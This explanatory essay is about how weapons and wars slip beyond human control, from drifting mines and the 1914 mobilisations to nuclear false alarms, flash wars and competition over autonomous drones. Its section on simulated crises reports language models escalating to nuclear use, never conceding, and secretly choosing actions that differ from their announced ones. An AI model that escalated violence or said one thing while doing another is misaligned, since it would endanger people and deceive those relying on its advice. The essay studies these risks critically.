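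None of these weapons changed its behaviour to stop people from disabling it. Divers could blow up a drifting mine, and Maersk's engineers could wipe an infected computer. A time limit is an effective remedy for weapons that stay active after their users want them to stop, but it works only if the weapon does nothing to prevent its own shutdown. The 1907 rule set a time limit for mines. Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, spread to many computers outside Iran, but its makers had programmed it to shut down after a certain date.

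## Wars that begin or grow without anyone choosing them

An accidental war is one that begins although no government decided to fight it. Such a war is harder to imagine than an accidental explosion, such as a drifting mine sinking a ship, because a war can't begin unless somebody gives orders and many people follow them. *The problem with accidental war* (Quackenbush, 2023) describes the usual picture as a crisis that spirals out of control until fighting breaks out "despite no one having decided to go to war."

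People often confuse accidental war with miscalculation, in which a government decides to fight, or to run a serious risk of war, because it is wrong about something important, such as whether its rival will back down. They also confuse it with a chosen war that lasts longer than expected. Vladimir Putin chose to invade Ukraine in February 2022, but he miscalculated and got a much longer war than he wanted. He expected to win quickly, and *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024) reports that Russian battalions on the border carried only a few days' rations.

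Kapitonenko argues in *Mistaken and Accidental Wars* that a war wasn't necessarily a mistake just because it was lost. On this view, leaders make a mistake only if they take a bad bet given the information they could reasonably have had at the time.

### July 1914

The First World War is the usual example of an accidental war. On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it on July 28, after Germany had promised its support. Russia backed Serbia and ordered its whole army to mobilise on July 30. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and on Russia's ally France on August 3. Britain joined the next day, after German troops had entered Belgium.

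Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's argument that railway timetables "imposed" the First World War on Europe's statesmen. To mobilise, a government called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier by train. Each unit had to catch a particular train at a set hour, and according to The National Archives in Britain, the schedule was so tight that nobody could change it once it had started. Germany's war plan made this worse because it depended on Russia mobilising slowly. The plan left few troops in the east and sent most of the army through Belgium to defeat France first, so it would fail if Russia got a long head start. Once Russia mobilised, German generals therefore wanted to attack France within days, even though the quarrel was about Serbia.

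On August 1, a misleading report from London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. Kaiser Wilhelm II told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east instead. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The general in charge of the army's railways later wrote a book to show that he could have done it. In *War by train timetable*, Ham likewise thinks that stopping the trains was difficult but technically possible. The Kaiser had no alternative ready because his general staff had decided in 1913, while Germany was at peace, to stop updating its separate plan for an attack in the east.

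Barbara Tuchman's bestseller *The Guns of August* (1962) made Taylor's kind of explanation famous. In Tuchman's account, the heads of state tried to back away at the last moment but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward." In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate how well this explanation fits the documents. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the explanation has always appealed to people partly because it excuses the politicians.

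Trachtenberg argues that the politicians knew what they were risking. On July 24 and 25, Russian ministers approved secret preparations that would let the army mobilise faster. They could have taken these steps openly if they had thought them safe. They also knew that Germany was likely to respond, because its plan depended on speed. On July 30, the French urged the Russians to say they were slowing their preparations while continuing them.

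Even so, Trachtenberg accepts part of the older view, calling the argument that mobilisation cut diplomacy short "largely correct". At 3 a.m. on July 30, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution, and the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, was offering to help arrange one. Russia's general mobilisation left no time for negotiation. But Trachtenberg adds that governments had become interested in a settlement because of the threat of war. Bethmann changed course only when he learned that Russia had begun to mobilise against Austria-Hungary.

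Two others in the debate among Jervis and colleagues consider this too kind to Germany. Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a local one because they expected Russia to become too strong to beat, and Stephen Schuker reaches a similar conclusion. If they are right, the order in which the armies mobilised hardly matters. Jarausch (1969), in *The illusion of limited war*, argues instead that Bethmann took a gamble, backing a local war in the Balkans and accepting the risk of a continental one in the hope of dividing Russia, France and Britain.

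All of these historians describe a war that somebody chose. Herwig, summarising the work of eleven scholars, reports that about five to ten people made the decision in each country they studied. Some of those people wanted war, and others accepted a serious risk of it. Taylor was right about a narrower point, that the war plans left diplomats only a few days and turned a Balkan dispute into an attack on France. The plans rested on a belief, described in Van Evera's *Cult of the Offensive* (1984), that attackers would have the advantage and wars would be short.

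Governments largely controlled the decision to fight in 1914, but not the war that followed. The German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires had all collapsed by the end of 1922. France recovered Alsace-Lorraine and Serbia became the core of Yugoslavia, so a few governments got part of what they wanted, but their losses were greater than any of them had expected.

### Whether any war has begun by accident

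In *The Causes of War*, the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey examined nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found hardly any that began by accident. But Pottinger and Turpin quote him as saying that "the length and bloodiness of the war" are often unintended. Blainey thought wars begin when leaders become optimistic about what they can gain by fighting.

Pottinger and Turpin apply this to China and the United States. In 1999 an American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. People died both times, but neither country seriously considered war. They conclude that an accident can give a government a pretext for war but can't cause one, and they worry that fear of accidental war makes Washington timid over Taiwan. But neither government wanted war in 1999 or 2001, so these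 incidents are weak evidence about a crisis in which each expects the other to attack.

Quackenbush (2023) also holds that modern research shows deliberate choices led to war in 1914. Several theories of war still assume that accidental wars happen, including theories of deterrence and the "spiral model", in which each side's defensive measures frighten the other into taking more. If there have been no accidental wars, proponents of these theories need to explain what the theories describe.

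Japan's conquest of Manchuria complicates Blainey's claim. In September 1931, officers of the Japanese army seized the Chinese city of Mukden without permission from Tokyo, and the army went on to conquer Manchuria. Blainey doesn't consider this case accidental, since the officers knew what they were doing. But the government in Tokyo had not decided to fight, and accepted the conquest afterwards. Whether this was an accidental war depends on whether a few officers' choice counts as a choice by their country.

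The economist Thomas Schelling, who greatly influenced American nuclear strategy, explained how sensible leaders could end up in a war that none of them had chosen. Few people would believe a government that threatened to start a nuclear war over a distant island, but it can credibly threaten to do something that might get out of hand, such as sending warships to stop another country's ships. Kapitonenko describes loss of control in such cases as a strategic instrument. If a crisis has ten risky steps like this, and each has a 3% chance of starting a war, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, even though nobody decides to fight.

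A Cold War essay in The New York Review of Books suggested that war could also begin more mechanically, if an alert in the American or Soviet warning system set off an alert in the other. Such a war would be accidental only in the sense that neither side had wanted it. Trachtenberg's evidence makes it hard to accept the essay's claim that the same thing happened in 1914. The essay's argument about speed is much stronger. Most of the wars that Blainey studied took days or weeks to begin, so leaders had time to decide, but a missile can fly between the United States and Russia in about half an hour.

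### What the screens showed

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff unanimously recommended attacking the island. President Kennedy was wary, partly because he had just read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, according to *100 years after World War I, what have we learned?* (Los Angeles Times, 2014). Tuchman's theory may have helped prevent a war, even though it was a poor explanation of how war began in 1914.

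During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted to avoid war but had trouble controlling their own forces. Glaeser (2025) treats this difficulty as one of the crisis's two main lessons. On October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. The same day, American ships' crews dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, later said that Savitsky ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and that another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing.

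The next morning, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. Officers knew that the alarm was false only when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

On November 9, 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without him aboard. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations and within minutes confirmed that there were no missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. On June 3, 1980, the screens showed two missiles, then 200, and the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed nothing.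 Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip that cost 46 cents. A Senate report that year counted roughly 150 false alarms in 18 months serious enough for officers to confer about a possible attack.

The best-known false alarm came on September 26, 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov later said he hadn't expected the United States to start a war with only five missiles and hadn't trusted the new system. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellite as missile exhaust.

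These incidents depended on single people to different degrees. In 1979 and 1980, many officers had access to other sensors, and several of them would have had to make the same mistake. Petrov was more isolated, but his job was to report, and his superiors could still have waited for the radars before the Soviet leadership decided anything. The submarine is the most worrying case because its officers could not ask anyone and may have been able to fire without a code from Moscow. However, the main evidence for how close they came to firing is Orlov's recollection, which is disputed.

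In most of these cases people had a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, an alarm is about a thousand times more likely to be false than real. If the two countries are close to war and the chance is one in a hundred, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. This makes a false alarm much more dangerous in a crisis, even if the machine is no less reliable. The same is true of a mistaken intelligence report, such as the one about a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026.

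### Whether the peace since 1945 was luck

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in 1983 that the world had come close to nuclear war more than once and that its luck couldn't last forever. The historian Paul Schroeder disagreed. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply to History?* (1985), he answers a mathematician who had told him that nuclear war was statistically bound to happen as long as nuclear weapons existed.

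Schroeder pointed out that in May 1984 the peace among the great powers became the longest since Roman times, passing the record of nearly 39 years set between 1815 and 1854. He credited this to changes in politics. Over the previous two centuries, rebels, terrorists and small states had often tried to start major wars, but they succeeded only when a great power wanted or allowed it. After 1945, both superpowers used diplomacy mainly to limit and end wars rather than to win them outright. Most modern states also existed to promote trade and industry, unlike seventeenth-century monarchies, which had armies partly to seize territory. Fear of nuclear weapons helped too. Schroeder wrote that he was arguing against fatalism rather than for optimism, and he admitted that his case was partial and that governments had a lamentable record on controlling nuclear weapons.

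This is a good explanation of why no great power chose a major war. It works less well for false alarms, which can happen when nobody wants to fight. Schroeder thought the most dangerous moments had ended in 1962, but he was writing before the public knew about Petrov. His argument still applies partly to false alarms, because officers who don't expect an attack are more likely to look for a fault in the equipment.

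The record of peace is also too short to settle the question by itself. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so two rival states have been able to start a nuclear war by accident for about 77 years. If the chance of such a war were 1% a year, the probability of getting through all 77 years without one would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next hundred years would be about 63%.

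At 95% confidence, the record excludes only yearly rates above about 3.8%. This threshold is the yearly chance p that solves (1 − p)⁷⁷ = 0.05. At any higher rate, 77 quiet years in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. At a rate of 0.1%, the probability of such a record is about 93%, only twice as high as at a rate of 1%.

These calculations assume that the chance is the same every year and that the years are independent. Neither is true, since 1962 was far more dangerous than 1995, and a bad scare may make governments more careful. Schroeder's list of the most dangerous episodes includes the Berlin blockade, the Korean War, the Hungarian and Suez crises of 1956, two later Berlin crises and Cuba. If each of these seven had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of surviving them all was about 48%. Either good management or luck could therefore explain the absence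 of nuclear war. To tell them apart, Schroeder needs evidence about what governments did, which he supplies for deliberate wars but not for accidental ones.

### Flash war

Computers could also shorten the time leaders have from half an hour to a few seconds. A flash war is a rapid escalation caused by automated systems that react to one another faster than people can intervene. No flash war is known to have happened so far. The name comes from the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 9%, much of it within a few minutes, and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

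American regulators traced the crash largely to one investment firm's automated order to sell contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's program was instructed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs, also following their instructions, bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. This increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. Economists still argue about how much this order contributed, and prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the market that day.

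These contracts stopped falling when the Chicago exchange automatically suspended trading in them for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices rose. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, some at a penny a share.

A stock exchange can stop all traders at once because every trade passes through it. No institution can do the same to two armies. If one side pauses alone, it may lose ships or aircraft that the other side is still attacking, and nobody can undo a missile strike. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, but a hotline is little help if the fighting ends before anyone can use it. Pottinger and Turpin also note that China has suspended military communication with the United States several times.

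Suppose two navies have automated defences, each set to answer a hostile act within two seconds with something slightly stronger. One ship's computer misclassifies a radar signal as preparation to fire and jams the radar. The other ship answers with a warning shot, and the responses keep escalating. After ten responses, the ships may be firing missiles, and at most 20 seconds have passed, the time the frigate officer in the opening section needed to judge a single contact.

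This example works only because both governments let their computers attack without human approval. They could instead allow automatic fire only at incoming missiles and require a person to approve firing on ships. The market comparison also overstates how fast some kinds of war can move, since ships and troops take hours or days to reach their positions. Flash war is most plausible where the weapons are already close together or the attacks are electronic. Someone who sees military technology as a tool can fairly say that governments would have chosen to create this danger, but each might do so because it feared losing to a faster rival.

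### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how AI models make decisions in a crisis. Most of these tests use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In an early test from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, all now long out of date, run invented countries while another model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

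*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a much more elaborate tournament with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The games lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. If a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with something more extreme. Only the model affected knew that this was an accident.

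In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

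Time pressure had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won 75% of the time. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

But the rules encouraged escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Some scenarios also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Real leaders can lose their cities in a war that they have technically won. Payne seems to have modelled the two fictional leaders on Kennedy and Khrushchev, who made a deal in which both gave something up.

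*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models single questions instead of playing out a whole crisis, and found much more restraint. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Eight models answered each version of every scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

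Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns and two players, so the models made about 31 choices per game. If they had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, they would use them at least once in about 47% of games, which is only half of Payne's figure. The rewards for escalation and an opponent that was also escalating may account for much of the rest, though the studies had only one model, GPT-5.2, in common.

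The models in the second study were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. The models chose these options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, since real states have different nuclear policies.

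Even the language of a question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models on an escalating crisis in which the first nine rounds were scripted and the model chose only the tenth move. Only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A commander who relied on such a model could get different advice about the same crisis depending on the language used.

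None of this shows how likely a real war is. The models' decisions had no real consequences, and no nuclear power has fought the kind of war needed to check the simulations. Jensen and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so their results can't show whether officers would be more consistent. An earlier experiment with a simulated crisis between the United States and China did include national-security experts, and its results showed that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

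Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An AI model is therefore more likely to influence such a decision through the reports and options that leaders see than by making the decision itself. Testing this influence would require officers who receive a model's advice under pressure and can reject it, and a game between two models has no such officers.

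## Military competition that no single state controls

A government that promises to keep people in charge of its own nuclear weapons can't make that promise for its rivals. Some writers think competition between states is the most important way military technology escapes control. In their view, every state may control its own weapons and still have to adopt ones that no state wanted, because a state that holds back becomes vulnerable to one that doesn't. This happened to the two invented navies in the opening section, which responded sensibly to each other for ten years and both ended up poorer and less safe.

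Military competition is beyond any single state's control only if it pushes states to adopt a weapon that they would prefer nobody had. Evidence of the push is much easier to find than evidence of the preference.

### From Ellul to Dafoe

Technological determinism is the claim that technology develops and shapes society in ways that human choices do little to alter. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a gloomy version in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used *la technique* to mean all the methods people adopt because they are efficient, including administration and propaganda as well as machines. Ellul thought that once people can rank two methods by efficiency, they no longer really choose between them.

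In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner argued that people could lose control of technology even though no machine had a will. They introduce one invention after another without knowing the effects, and so drift in directions they did not choose. They also adjust their aims to suit the means they already have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, an air force that has spent a fortune on bombers may come to favour the kind of war that bombers can win.

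A later generation of historians and sociologists thought this was far too abstract. When they studied how particular inventions developed, they found people with interests and ideas who argued about what to build. Early bicycles came in several forms, and nobody knew which would become standard. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who began a doctorate in a department that took this approach, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that his teachers there regarded technological determinism as a straw man that no serious person defended.

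Dafoe defended a version of technological determinism in a 2015 article. He argued that scholars tend to find choices when they study people closely and trends when they study centuries, and that both groups can be right about what they study. In the interview, he compared the determinist to someone who has noticed a real pattern, that high tide comes when the moon is overhead, but still needs a mechanism to explain it.

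Dafoe argues that "military–economic competition" "forces us through" the doors that technology opens. This answers an old objection to determinism, which held that nobody has to go through them. If one group gains an advantage from a new weapon, the others must adopt it or risk losing their land and resources to that group. This explanation doesn't require technology to have a will of its own, or anybody to want the result.

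Dafoe's theory also holds only under certain conditions. The technology has to give a real advantage, since rivals can ignore one that doesn't. Rivals must also be able to reach each other, and the competition must be severe and last long enough for laggards to suffer. The theory is therefore about whole societies over decades or centuries, and a single ministry still has plenty of room to choose in a given year. Dafoe also thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

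There is some evidence that this pressure varies as the theory predicts. A study summarised by PoliSciData found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states and they compete harder. The shifts in power came before the changes in adoption, as they should if competition is the cause. But this evidence concerns only the speed of adoption, and countries may adopt useful technologies quickly because they want them rather than because competition forces them to.

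States are at peace most of the time, so Dafoe has to explain how military competition can drive decisions in peacetime. He says that people anticipate it. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel so they don't have to crash an aircraft to learn that the wing is bad, and governments likewise buy weapons because they can imagine losing without them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a government that faces a real threat will buy much the same weapons as one that has convinced itself of an imaginary one.

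### Two states and a human in the loop

A simple game shows how two states could end up with a result neither wants. Each state decides whether to keep a human in the loop to approve every drone attack or to let its drones attack faster on their own. The first number for each result is how good it is for state A, and the second is how good it is for state B.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
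|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops approval** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose they play once. If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A does better by dropping approval whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

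Real states meet again and again, which gives them a way out. Suppose each keeps approval until it sees the other drop it, and then drops it for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value that a state places today on a point it will receive next round. At δ = 0.9, a point next round is worth nine-tenths of a point now. Keeping approval forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping approval is at least as good if

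3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 2δ,

which means that δ must be at least 1/2. Most governments that expect to last more than a few years should manage that.

Now suppose that cheating goes unseen for five rounds. The cheat gets 4 five times before the other side reacts, and the condition becomes

3 ≥ 4(1 − δ⁵) + 2δ⁵.

This requires δ⁵ to be at least 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.87. In general, if cheating stays hidden for n rounds, δⁿ must be at least 1/2.

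Even a patient government can fall below the threshold of 0.87, because δ also covers the chance that the arrangement ends for some other reason. Suppose each round is a year. A government that values next year's benefits 5% less than this year's, and sees a 10% chance each year of a war that would end the arrangement, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. It would keep its word if cheating were discovered at once, but not if cheating stayed hidden for five years. Restraint is therefore weakest between states that expect to fight, even though they need it most.

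Weapons whose autonomy lies in software make cheating unusually easy to hide. Satellites can count battleships in a harbour or missile silos in a field, but a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a state could change one into the other with an update. Inspectors who read the code wouldn't know whether the army changed it after they left, so even an honest state couldn't prove that it was keeping the rules. A state could also require approval throughout peacetime and drop it in the first hour of a war.

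States could partly avoid this problem by limiting things that inspectors can see, such as the number of drones or where they are based. They could also ban attack drones that have no communications link, since nobody can approve an attack by a drone that can't receive messages. These limits would be cruder than a rule about human approval, but they may last longer because others can check them.

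The result also depends heavily on the payoffs. If autonomous drones hit the wrong targets so often that dropping approval alone is worth only 2.5, neither state gains by going first. Restraint can then hold even in a single round, as long as each state trusts the other to hold back. If instead state A is well ahead in AI and expects to dominate when both drop approval, that outcome might be worth 3.5 to A, and A would reject even a ban that inspectors could verify perfectly. A would be getting what it wants from the competition, so the competition would not be outside every state's control.

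### Weapons that states did without

Walton (2019), in *Technological Determinism(s) and the Study of War*, notes that military historians have mostly avoided the debate about technological determinism, though they can assume determinism without noticing. The most useful tests of determinism are cases where states could have acquired a weapon but chose not to.

Dafoe's own example is Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using large numbers of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, returned the country to swords by bringing gunmakers under central control and ordering fewer and fewer guns. According to Dafoe, the government paid gunmakers not to make guns until the Japanese had forgotten how to make them. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived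 from the United States with steam warships and demanded trade. Fifteen years later the shogunate was gone, and the new government began copying Western industry and weapons.

Historians of Japan have objected to much of this. The shoguns and regional lords kept large stocks of guns, and government forces used them against the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. Villagers owned many more, which they used to scare wild boar and deer away from crops. Japanese gunsmiths also kept their skills, and one of them, Kunitomo Ikkansai, was building air guns around 1820. It would be more accurate to say that Japan stopped improving its guns because it had hardly anyone to fight. The Tokugawa had ended the civil wars, and the sea kept foreigners away.

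The corrected history still fits Dafoe's theory. The shoguns could choose their own policy on guns while they had no serious military rival, and they lost that freedom when one reached them. But because they had no such rival, their case is a poor example of restraint between competitors and offers little guidance for two states that each fear the other's drones.

Poison gas in the Second World War is a much better example. In the First World War, German interest in gas came partly from fear of French work on it, according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, a 2021 article by Paul Scharre. Both sides suffered from gas, and neither gained much. In the next war, the main powers in Europe all had large stocks of gas but didn't use it on the battlefield on any significant scale, even when they were losing. Germany had made thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies didn't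 have.

Fear of retaliation probably did more to keep Germany from using gas in combat than the 1925 treaty banning it, which had no means of enforcement. Moral scruples can't have been the reason, since Germany was murdering people with gas in its extermination camps. Hitler's advisers told him that the Allies probably had nerve agents too, though they did not. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany, and they advised against it. Japan repeatedly used gas in China, which could do little to retaliate.

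This is close to the repeated game with quick detection. An army that comes under gas attack knows it immediately and can reply within days. But fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because the same governments also feared retaliation against their cities and bombed each other's cities anyway. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with bombing and submarine warfare, and attributed much of the difference to the culture of each service. Air forces had built their plans around bombing, while most generals disliked gas and had no plans that depended on it. If Legro is right, an army's training can matter as much as its enemy's actions.

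Cheating on biological weapons stayed hidden for years. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, including the work at Sverdlovsk that led to the anthrax leak of 1979. Western governments had suspicions but didn't learn the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old facilities in 1991.

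If cheating can stay hidden for fourteen years, cooperation in the game requires a discount factor of about 0.95, so the Soviet decision to cheat isn't surprising. The American decision not to follow is surprising if competition forces states to adopt what their rivals adopt. In the early 1980s Washington accused Moscow of breaking the convention, but it didn't resume making biological weapons. It could keep complying because the Soviet Union gained little by cheating. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its generals had never found biological weapons very useful because they are slow and hard to aim.

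Blinding lasers were easier still to ban. When states agreed on the ban in October 1995, the US Army had been preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The army cancelled its laser the same month. Armies gave up very little because they could keep their laser rangefinders, and widespread use of blinding lasers would have been hard to hide because many soldiers would have had burned retinas.

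These cases suggest that states can hold back when a weapon adds little to what they already have, or when an enemy would notice its use and could reply in kind. Restraint looks harder with autonomy, because it could be very useful and outsiders can hardly detect it.

### Why missiles became accurate

Competition may also leave states more choice about how a weapon develops than about whether to have it. Nuclear missiles became far more accurate during the Cold War. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed many of the engineers and officers involved for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) and concluded that this was not inevitable, although many people saw it as the natural course of the technology.

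Missiles became more accurate only because some organizations pushed for accuracy. The US Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which takes a near-direct hit, and Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was eager to build ever better guidance. The US Navy at first needed less accuracy because its Polaris missile, which entered service in 1960, only had to threaten cities from submarines that could survive a first strike. The navy adopted the goal of destroying silos later, after years of argument in Washington. Airlines used related navigation equipment but wanted it cheap and reliable, so its makers didn't pursue the extreme accuracy that missile designers wanted.

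Both superpowers ended up with very accurate missiles whatever their admirals had wanted in 1960, which supports the determinist view of the technology's general direction. But people in a few offices and laboratories had real influence over how dangerous the rivalry became, because their decisions affected whether missiles could destroy silos. A country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them early.

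MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later argued that states could partly uninvent nuclear weapons, since building them takes skills that people pass on in person and lose when they stop practising. This would be much harder with autonomous weapons, because anybody with a copy of the software has most of what they need to build them.

### A race for speed

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for competition in military AI, though people often use it for competition they say is out of control. In his 2021 article, he used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more rivals increase military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Spending normally grows 4 or 5% a year, and in an arms race it grows more than 10%. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology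 like electricity, and most of the money behind it comes from companies that aren't building weapons.

The spending figure is now old, and money may be a poor measure of a technology that is cheap to copy. But the article's argument doesn't depend on the figure, because Scharre thinks the danger comes from a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. A state can face this dilemma without spending much.

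Scharre is most worried about speed. He often quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made worse but faster decisions. If the faster side wins, the other side has to automate as well. Both then end up with less control over the fighting and no advantage over each other. Some Chinese scholars have written of a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to follow. American writers call much the same thing hyperwar. A flash war would be one danger, but Scharre also asks how leaders could end a war that moves faster than they can decide.

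Machines already control a small part of war, the defence of ships and bases against incoming missiles. In Scharre's account to 80,000 Hours, that part grows over several decades until swarms of drones are fighting along a whole front. People could then change the general plan, like a coach on the sidelines, but couldn't step in during the fighting. He finds the idea of a speed limit on war appealing but doesn't know how anyone would enforce one.

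Scharre, however, says that armies can choose how they use automation, and that using it best matters more than getting it first. People also have abilities worth keeping. A commander can tell an officer to defend the ship but not start a war, and the officer will roughly understand, but Scharre is unsure whether an AI system would. If he is right, an army that dropped human approval everywhere would sometimes lose to one that kept it in the right places, and competition would then favour keeping it there.

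Pressure for speed can also lead a programme to skip tests. The article's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. The programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which then caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. No rival was close to fielding a better aircraft of this kind, so a government that wants to prevent such shortcuts can start with its own deadlines.

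### The Pentagon's hurry

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, like other normal technologies, but they make an exception for the military. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) tries to explain why armies are different. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, contrasts armies with hospitals, which have many AI tools but adopt them cautiously because doctors can be sued for mistakes. In war, even a small advantage may decide a battle, so armies have a reason to adopt AI before they know how well it works.

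Sullivan also argues that armies don't suffer the consequences of most of their mistakes. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, partly so that it wouldn't matter if one of them failed. Taxpayers cover the losses. A programme called "Test in Ukraine" lets foreign companies try out weapons at the front, where Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk. Secrecy also protects bad systems. A judge will notice if a chatbot invents a legal case, but few outsiders can check whether a targeting system picked the right house.

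Sullivan treats the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 as the clearest sign of the hurry to adopt AI. The strategy describes adoption as a race and tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment." Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

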